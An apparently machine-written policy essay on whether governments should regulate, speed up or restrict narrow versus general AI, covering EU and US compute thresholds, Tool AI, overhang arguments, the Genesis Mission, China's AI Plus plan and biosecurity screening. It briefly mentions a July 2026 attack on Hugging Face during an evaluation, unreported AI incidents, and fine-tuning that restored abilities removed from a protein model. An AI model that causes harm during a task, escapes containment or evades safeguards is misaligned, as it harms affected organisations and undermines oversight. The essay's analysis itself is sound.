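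Narayanan and Kapoor also think that regulation can stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety. Cruise, a self-driving car company, deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, and they think this is a big part of why it fell behind. They admit that social media went differently. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act.

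They would put most defences against deliberate misuse outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Their general aim is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Since nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, they prefer policies that help under many different assumptions, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

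A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Requiring companies to get government approval for every new model would meet at least the first two conditions. The essay also concedes that governments, especially in Washington, have been bad at investing in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while an emergency order needs only one signature.

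Some of their opponents might support the same policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects their forecast but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing AI could weaken a country's defences if its adversaries didn't slow down too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist and Khan responded to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI, and propose preparatory measures that would be worth taking regardless.

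The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for the neutral position. It happened during an evaluation, so a law that covered only the use of finished products would not have applied. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to AI-enabled attacks is to strengthen the targets, which would have helped Hugging Face but gives developers less reason to contain their own experiments than a legal duty would.

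### Neutral in aim but not in effect

Even a rule that isn't meant to change the pace of AI development will change it. Suppose testing and paperwork for a model cost $2 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 20% of that revenue, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. The small company may give up, and its larger competitor may gain customers.

Legal certainty can instead speed up the adoption of AI. A bank may refuse to buy an AI system until it knows who is liable for mistakes, so a clear rule could increase sales. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online transactions. When the European Commission published its guidance on AI models in July 2025, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said legal certainty would help companies "to innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness'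 *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable.

Rules can also unintentionally shift the balance between narrow and general AI. If the law imposes heavy duties on developers of general-purpose models and none on developers of specialised ones, some developers will specialise. If a narrow medical product needs years of trials but a chatbot that answers the same medical questions doesn't, investors may fund the chatbot instead. The size of the shift depends on where the law draws the line between narrow and general AI.

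### Whether anyone can draw the line

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that no rule could separate narrow AI from early work on AGI clearly enough for government policy. They thought the difference was real but could not turn it into a rigorous test. They asked how clever a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before it counted as a step towards dangerous AGI. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests of progress towards AGI, without reaching a definite conclusion. Even OpenCog, which Goertzel designed as an AGI project, contained learning modules that worked as narrow AI, and its developers had built some of them largely for narrow uses.

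The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was more optimistic. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he and Joshua Fox proposed review boards like those that approve medical research. A board of AI experts would decide whether each research proposal concerned a system for a limited domain or might lead to full AGI. Limited-domain work could proceed. Work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI could lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban, with an exception for safety research. In the later survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy treat narrow AI and AGI as separate categories "merely for the sake of simplicity" and say the real difference may be less clear, but a review board would have to sort actual proposals into those categories.

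Such a board would have to predict how other people will use a method. In 2017 the inventors of the transformer, on which language models now depend, presented it mainly as a better way to translate text. The algorithm that DeepSeek later simplified to train R1 came out the same year, with tests on robots and games. A board would very likely have approved both proposals as narrow. To stop them, a stricter board would have had to treat much harmless research as suspect.

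Boards would work better for proposals that explicitly aim to build AGI or require an enormous training run. But the companies with the money for such runs don't usually apply for research grants, so a board would also need legal power over private research. No major jurisdiction has adopted Yampolskiy's scheme. Legislators have mostly left research unregulated and tried to classify models instead, which is easier because they can examine what someone has built or is about to build.

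### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

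The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies a way to check whether a model counts as general-purpose and so carries legal duties. A model probably counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this combination of training compute and output type after deciding that it was not feasible to list all the tasks a general model must perform.

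The Commission gives language special weight because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission includes them because people can ask for a wide variety of pictures. The threshold of $10^{23}$ is roughly the amount of computation that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft set the threshold ten times lower, so the final version covers fewer models.

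These tests only create a presumption. A model that passes them may still be narrow, and one that fails may still be general, so the classification ultimately depends on whether the model can do many different things, as the Commission's examples show.

| Model | Training computation | Passes the computation and output tests? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes | Likely |
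| Weak language model with few abilities | $10^{22}$ FLOP | No, too little computation | No |
| Speech transcription | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes, since it writes text | No, if it only transcribes |
| Songs from written lyrics | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes, since it produces sung words | No, if it only makes music |
| Chess or video games | $10^{24}$ FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Weather forecasting | $10^{24}$ FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |

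The output test matters because a test based on computation alone would have counted game-playing programs as the first general-purpose models. Programs such as AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, were the first to exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*.

### Classifying a chess model and a language model

For example, a company might use $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model only to play chess. The model passes the first test, with ten times the computation required. It fails the second because it outputs chess moves, not language, images or video. The company then checks whether the model is unusually broad. It can only play chess, which confirms that it is outside the rules for general-purpose models.

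The model would still be narrow if it wrote its moves as text, such as "Nf3" for a knight move, for the same reason as the transcription model. This case is a little harder because someone could argue that the model generates language and so passes both tests.

For the language model, DeepSeek-R1 is a useful example because its maker published the figures. A common rule of thumb for the computation $C$ in training is

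$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. R1's base model uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about 33 times the threshold, even without the later reinforcement learning. R1 also passes the output test because it generates text. It can write code, solve mathematics problems and answer questions on a wide range of subjects, so there is no reason to make an exception, and R1 is a general-purpose model.

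The Act puts the most advanced models in a category called "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. R1, which Andreessen called AI's Sputnik moment, used about a third of that, so the presumption doesn't apply, although the Commission can still put a model in this category because of its abilities or impact.

The classification determines what the developer has to do. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, though open-source models can be exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must notify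 the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete, so this part of the Act covers development as well as use.

Goertzel and Pitt were right that nobody has found an exact rule. The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" still has no definition, and the guidelines are not binding. But the law can be useful without an exact rule. Tax inspectors and judges apply imprecise categories every day, and most models are easy to classify. The Commission also set itself an easier task than Goertzel and Pitt did, because it has to recognise models with many uses, while they wanted to know which systems were early steps towards AGI.

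Misclassification also has milder consequences. A company that the Commission wrongly treats as a provider of a general-purpose model has to write some extra documents. If the classification led to a ban, companies would have far more reason to contest it and to design models that fell just outside the definition. The hardest case may be a model that learns unfamiliar games or controls many kinds of robot but never produces language. It would fail the output test even if it was more general than many chatbots, and the Commission would have to rely entirely on the exception for unusual breadth.

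### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set higher thresholds. Developers had to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government if a model took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. These thresholds applied only until officials could write a fuller definition. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, knew of no model above the general threshold at the time, but one appeared to exceed the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

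The biological limit applied stricter scrutiny to models that could be narrow. A protein model that cannot write a sentence may still help somebody design a dangerous virus. In Europe, a protein model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP would probably escape the rules for general-purpose models, since it produces sequences of amino acids instead of language. A government that judges danger by generality can miss such a model.

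California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers "frontier models". These must be trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Their training must also have taken more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A giant chess engine would not meet the requirements for generality, and a protein model probably wouldn't either. California dropped the lower limit for biological models.

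Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries come closer to addressing the Hugging Face problem than a law about products would. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They don't need permission to train or release a model.

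New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Must the model be general? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | $10^{23}$, as a guide | Yes | In force |
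| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$, as a presumption | Yes | In force |
| US order, large models | $10^{26}$ | Not under the interim limit | Revoked in 2025 |
| US order, biological models | $10^{23}$ | No | Revoked in 2025 |
| California | $10^{26}$ | Yes | In force |
| New York | $10^{26}$ | Yes | Starts in January 2027 |

R1 would count as a general-purpose model in Europe but not as a frontier model in California, where the threshold is about 30 times the computation used to train its base model. Europe uses its threshold of $10^{23}$ operations to separate general models from narrow ones, while California uses its threshold of $10^{26}$ to identify the largest general models.

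### What a compute threshold misses

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available way to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Regulators can measure it, developers know it before training begins, and it tends to rise with capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* objects that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. Cohere sells language models, so these rules may affect its business, but the objection has some force because the link between compute and capability keeps changing.

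By the estimate that Genewein and colleagues use, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If a given level of ability takes $C_0$ operations today, after $t$ years it will take

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

An ability that needs $10^{25}$ operations now would need about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ in three years, far below Europe's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models with that ability would have to lower the threshold, which would also bring in many low-compute models that are less worrying. The Commission can partly address this because it interprets the systemic-risk category as covering whatever the most advanced models can do at the time, and it has the power to change the threshold.

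A training threshold also doesn't count what people add afterwards. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved with a different harness and no extra training. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe is a bigger problem for thresholds, because every model in the network could be below every threshold, and a regulator who counted each model's computation separately would see nothing unusual.

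These gaps would be serious if the threshold alone determined how a model was regulated. They matter less when the threshold is what the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls a regulatory trigger, which leads only to reports and evaluations. Evaluators can then examine what the model does, including with tools and other agents.

That depends on companies reporting what they find. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Unclear reporting rules are a more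 basic weakness in a policy that relies on evidence than a badly chosen threshold.

### High-risk uses

Another set of rules in the AI Act fits the neutral position much better. These rules apply to "high-risk" uses, however general or narrow the system is. They cover products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, and listed sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure.

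The Act would put strict duties on a program that only ranks job applications and almost none on a chess engine, though both are equally narrow, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. A general-purpose model can also become part of a high-risk system if a company uses it to rank applicants. The company then has duties for that use, and the model's developer has separate duties for the model.

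Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a whole area such as insurance or hiring should count as high-risk, since the tasks within it vary so much. In hiring, for example, one system might decide whom to hire while another only turns scanned application forms into text. The Act partly allows for this variation. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't significantly influence the decision, unless it builds profiles of people. "Narrow" here describes the system's role in a decision, so a general-purpose model used only to sort documents might qualify for the exemption.

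Companies were due to start following most of these rules in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets them sell hiring and credit-scoring systems without these safeguards for another 16 months. This shows how oversight affects pace even when lawmakers say they only want to get the details right.

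### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

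The accord is a very light version of the neutral position because it calls for evidence without setting a speed. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit (2026). An outside auditor could still find problems that a company had missed or preferred not to mention. But if the auditor objects to a profitable release, the company can legally ignore the advice.

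On the timetable as it stood in October, AI rules will be only partly in force in December 2026. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, begin on 2 December. California's law will be in force, and New York's will take effect a few weeks later, with registration of developers beginning in November (WXXI News, 2026).

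Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to regulate use first and development only in exceptional cases. Europe has instead regulated development first. In December the developer of a large language model will have to document its training, while the maker of a narrow program that rejects job applicants will have another year before the high-risk rules apply.

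## Speeding narrow AI up

A government could also try to speed up narrow AI by paying for research, opening public data or buying the products. Some advocates think that narrow systems could provide most of the benefits of AGI at less risk. Others want to speed up only the systems that protect people from dangerous technologies. A third argument, which is about AGI rather than narrow AI, is that delaying AGI now would make progress more sudden later. If that is right, a government that accepted the first argument and held AGI back could cause a sudden jump in progress.

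### Tool AI as a substitute for AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, argues that developers should build "Tool AI" instead of AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI serves people under human control and doesn't combine all three. For example, a program that bids in auctions acts by itself but can do little else, and AlphaGo is extremely capable but only at Go.

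Tool AI is a broader category than narrow AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre also allows general systems that only answer questions, and general systems at human level but not above it. He wants people to make the important decisions. If a system acts by itself, its makers should be able to state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do for aircraft. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually guarantee, for example, that an off-switch will always work, but so far such proofs are possible only for short programs and simple properties.

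Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little if AI development stopped at tools. We already have nuclear physicists and biologists, so AI can help them without replacing them. Some of the most capable scientific systems are also small. By his figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. If computation were limited, developers could also use half of it for general training and the other half to make the model excellent at a few tasks.

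Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay cures for some diseases and counts this as a real drawback. He argues, however, that people could still build AGI later, when they know how to do it safely, and that "almost everyone" would then enjoy the benefits. But about 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would miss those benefits if the wait lasted ten years. AGI might have saved only a small fraction of them, but the case for waiting depends partly on the size of that fraction, as well as on the probability that AGI would cause a catastrophe.

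It is also unclear how many valuable jobs a narrow system can do. Aguirre mentions self-driving cars, which have a narrow task but need a lot of knowledge about the world to do it safely. A car has to predict, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road. If many useful tasks are like this, a substitute for AGI would need much of AGI's generality.

Faster progress on tools would not by itself slow AGI down. If a government doubled its spending on medical AI and changed nothing else, people would have better medical AI but face the same risk from AGI. Aguirre therefore combines Tool AI with limits on computing power and a ban, for now, on building AGI.

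### Whether tools would stay tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers from tools to agents, which act on their own. His first reason is economic. Suppose a trading program needs a second to find a good trade, and a person needs five minutes to approve it. The firm can make 12 trades an hour with approval and 3,600 without it, and its competitors can also choose to drop approval.

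Gwern's second reason is that agents can be better at thinking. A system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which software to use, while a pure tool has to wait for somebody to decide them. On this view, a developer who only wants better answers still has a reason to build an agent.

Events since 2016 largely support him. Reasoning models and coding agents, which choose many of their own steps, have spread quickly. Aguirre concedes part of the point in a footnote, writing that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

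But Gwern's argument is mainly a prediction about what happens when developers are free to compete. Governments already make airlines and drug companies accept slower methods for the sake of safety. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so their makers would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability. This could make an agent less profitable than a tool, if competitors abroad faced similar rules.

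The argument is also weaker for truly narrow systems. Letting AlphaFold decide what to do next would add little, because its users want only a protein's shape. A more general agent could use AlphaFold as a tool, which would make the agent more useful but wouldn't make AlphaFold an agent. The tools most likely to become agents are the general question-answering systems that Aguirre allows.

### What narrow AI supplies to AGI

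Narrow AI can help AGI developers even if it stays narrow. A chip bought to run medical models can later train a language model. Methods also spread, as the one behind DeepSeek-R1 did. And a company can spend its profits from a narrow product on AGI research.

How much this matters depends on the product. If other scientific models need as little computing as AlphaFold did, paying for more of them will add almost nothing to the demand for chips. Millions of robots or self-driving cars would add far more. General-purpose models now attract so much money that extra revenue from narrow AI probably makes little difference to them.

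Narrow AI's help in building AGI would matter more if governments adopted the limits on computing power that Aguirre wants. He expects Tool AI to need "huge amounts of specialized components" even under those limits, so the chip factories, data centres and trained engineers would remain. Tool AI could reduce the risk while the limits held, but much of what it takes to build AGI would be ready if a government later removed them or a company found a way round them.

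### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The underlying idea is much older. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical.

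Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare the approach to climate policy. Governments have promoted low-emission technologies without stopping people from using energy, and they could similarly delay technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include defences against a dangerous technology, ways of making it safer, and safer substitutes for it. Tool AI would be a substitute.

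The timing of a defensive technology matters as much as the technology itself. An AI system might, for example, find 100 flaws in a widely used program. If the program's owners get the system six months before criminals do and repair 15 flaws a month, only ten will be left to exploit. If both get it on the same day, the criminals start with all 100. Developing the system faster helps only if it gives defenders a lead, which a government could arrange by giving them early access.

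In 2025 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in software, and the finalists found 54 of them and repaired 43. This is good evidence that public money can speed up a protective use of AI. But the leading entries relied on general-purpose language models as well as conventional software tools, so this kind of protection benefits from progress in general AI and adds to demand for AGI developers' products.

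Another limit is that better design software may not deliver a vaccine much sooner. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Better software could have saved only those few days. It might help much more against HIV, for which nobody has found a design that works. For the next virus like Covid-19, it would be better to speed up trials and manufacturing. A model that designs proteins may also help somebody design a toxin, so officials would have to control access to some of the protective systems they paid for.

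Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Foreseeing the effects of general methods is difficult, as the history of the transformer shows, but it is easier for a finished product with a known use. Governments can therefore apply the idea more reliably to a particular vaccine or software scanner than to narrow AI as a whole.

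### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused computing power or knowledge that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump when work resumes. To avoid one, Goertzel and Pitt advised researchers in 2012 to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". They expected the same ideas to produce results more slowly on 2012 computers than on 2022 ones. Slow progress would give people time to study each new system and improve their theories of machine ethics. If serious work started later, developers with little interest in ethics could rush ahead on much faster machines.

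Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every $d$ years. After a delay of $T$ years, the same money buys

$$F = 2^{T/d}$$

times as much. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a ten-year delay allows five doublings, so $F = 2^5 = 32$. A laboratory that could afford 1,000 chips' worth of computing before the delay could afford the equivalent of 32,000 after it, with no increase in its budget.

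Without a delay, the laboratory would have had the same 32-fold increase in computing power, but in small steps. Its engineers would have seen what went wrong at twice the original power before they tried four times. After the delay they could go straight to 32 times, and a dangerous ability that would have appeared gradually might appear in a single training run. The argument is about the speed of the change and doesn't imply that a delay brings AGI earlier.

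However, the pace of chip improvement depends partly on AI developers, whose purchases fund much of the investment in new designs and factories. If a delay removed that demand, computing would probably get cheaper more slowly.

| Computing per dollar doubles every | Increase after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 times |
| 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |

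Spending on hardware would also grow more slowly. At Genewein and colleagues' estimated growth rates, cheaper chips and rising investment would increase the available computing power about 53-fold over three years of normal progress. If investment stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would increase it about 3.4-fold. Companies could not make up the difference immediately after the delay ended, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

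This reply is strong if a delay covers nearly all AI, but weaker if governments hold back AGI while promoting narrow AI, because narrow products sustain demand for chips. Researchers working on small models could also find more efficient algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, three years of this work would make the same amount of computing 27 times as useful. A policy of Tool AI would therefore need a plan for removing the limits gradually.

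Goertzel and Pitt's advice also made more sense in 2012 than it does now. They could say that AGI research was far too slow to outrun ethical theory, which would be hard to say in 2026. They had an interest in the conclusion, since they were building their own AGI system. An early start could even have shortened the time available, if a successful demonstration had brought in the money Goertzel hoped for.

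### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American programme for AI in science, on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), put the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that combines supercomputers, government data, AI models for particular sciences, and agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

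The department presented the platform in July 2026, about a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some of the audience were disappointed to see a recorded video. The department also announced the first 278 awards to research teams. Twelve larger awards, worth $159 million in total, followed in October. By then there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

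Most of the projects have narrow aims. One of the October awards is for a computer model of a fusion device, and another is for software that designs microchips for extreme cold and radiation. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train models on it. The department now calls all this "Super Intelligence for science", but we can't tell from the label how general the systems are.

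The Genesis Mission uses general-purpose models for much narrower aims. Scientists can use its platform to reach the most advanced commercial models without arranging their own contracts, and its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has stressed that it is "AI for something", in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. That describes the projects fairly, but the general-purpose models become more valuable as scientists come to depend on them.

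Funding is a problem for the Genesis Mission. By November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, much of it as computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* says Gil denied reports that his office was taking money from other research. If the reports are right, some narrow AI is advancing at the expense of other science.

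None of the results so far measures scientific productivity, which is unsurprising one year into a ten-year programme. The programme is too small to change the pace of AGI much, because the agencies' $5 billion is less than 1% of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

Aguirre had recommended a similar national investment in AI for science, which the Department of Energy would run with two other agencies, but as part of an alternative to a "Manhattan project" for AGI. Trump's order compares Genesis to the original Manhattan Project and presents it as part of a race for global dominance in AI.

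### China's AI Plus plan

China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy".

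Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists many ordinary policy tools that the plan relies on, including public datasets, clearer rights over training data, government funding and long-term investment by state-owned funds. The plan also calls for new AI laws and security checks, so China is combining faster adoption with oversight.

Chinese officials have reported wide use of AI, though some of their figures show little recent change. In July 2026 they said that more than 30% of large industrial firms had adopted AI (Global Times, *More than 30% of China's large industrial enterprises have adopted AI*, 2026). In December they again said more than 30%, this time for larger manufacturers (Global Times, *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (People's Daily Online, 2026) had given the same 1.2 trillion yuan value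 for the core AI industry in 2025. These figures are rounded minimums, so there may have been growth that they don't show.

Consumer use has grown. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 43% of the population, and more than 700 million by the middle of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). Companies shipped over 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. These figures don't directly measure progress towards the 70% target, because people can use a chatbot without owning a new device or using an agent. Some of the use may also not last, because Chinese technology companies have spent tens of billions of yuan on subsidies for AI services, including discounts on milk tea ordered through an assistant.

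The AI Plus plan promotes AI applications, but many of them are not narrow AI. A factory's inspection camera may do only one job, while the assistants and agents that the plan promotes are mostly general-purpose models. Three-quarters of China's generative AI users use it to answer questions. Bai Chong-En, an economist at Tsinghua University and a government adviser, wants China to keep investing in foundation models, the broad models on which developers build applications. He thinks finding good uses for them is more important, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026).

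China's draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes exploring ways to develop AGI, according to Xinhua's *Çin Hükümet Raporu* (2026). China is promoting AI applications at the same time, whereas Aguirre wants useful tools to replace the pursuit of AGI.

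## Restricting narrow AI, or restricting everything else

China and the United States both want more AI in their economies, but some people want governments to restrict part of it, and they disagree about which part. A few would restrict narrow AI broadly because it leads to AGI. Others would restrict only the narrow systems that are dangerous in themselves, such as some of those that design proteins. The proposals with the most support today would restrict the most general systems and leave narrow ones mostly alone.

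### Restricting narrow AI because it leads to AGI

Hardly anyone has argued for restricting narrow AI because it could lead to AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for "relinquishment", which means giving up technology that could lead to AGI, and the oldest one comes closest. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, perhaps half in jest, compared machines to evolving species and called for "war to the death" against all of them. He applied the stepping-stone claim to every machine, arguing that even harmless ones had to be destroyed because of what their descendants might become.

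Later writers had narrower targets. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested in 2000 that people might have to give up some AGI research, along with parts of nanotechnology and genetics. The environmental writer Bill McKibben thought AGI research should stop. Neither targeted ordinary narrow AI. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, which would have restricted narrow AI as a side effect and stopped weather models as well as AGI projects. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed his proposal could work.

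McKibben pointed out that societies have given up technologies before. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and ozone-damaging gases. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and the gases had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. They know of no general-purpose technology that people have given up for good, and they report that most writers reject broad relinquishment.

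A broad restriction looks even worse because, in the transfer experiments, skills carried over only within general-purpose models. A ban on medical scanners would harm patients and do little to slow the training of language models.

### Restricting dangerous narrow systems

Ray Kurzweil opposed broad relinquishment but accepted a "fine-grained" kind that bans dangerous parts of a technology and lets general work continue. Within narrow AI, the clearest case for such a ban is biological design tools, which are models that work with proteins, DNA or other biological molecules.

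One of the main defences against this is screening: companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes a test of that screening by a team led by Microsoft researchers. The team used design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern as more than 70,000 variants with unfamiliar sequences, many of which had nearly the same predicted shape as the originals. Some screening programs missed a large share of the variants. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the designs would be toxic.

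Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models called Evo to design whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, but the experiment makes it more plausible that a narrow model could help design a dangerous one.

Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. This precaution is easy to take, but it is weak when anyone can download the model, because a user can train it further on the missing viruses. Researchers who did this with Evo 2 recovered some of the missing ability. Developers could instead keep the riskiest models on their own computers and give access only to scientists whose identity and purpose they have checked. That would slow legitimate research a little and would not affect models that are already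 public.

Better screening of DNA orders seems the best place to start. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, and screening doesn't limit what AI researchers can build. Restrictions on models make most sense for the few that developers train on data about dangerous viruses. Both measures would be just as justified if AGI were impossible.

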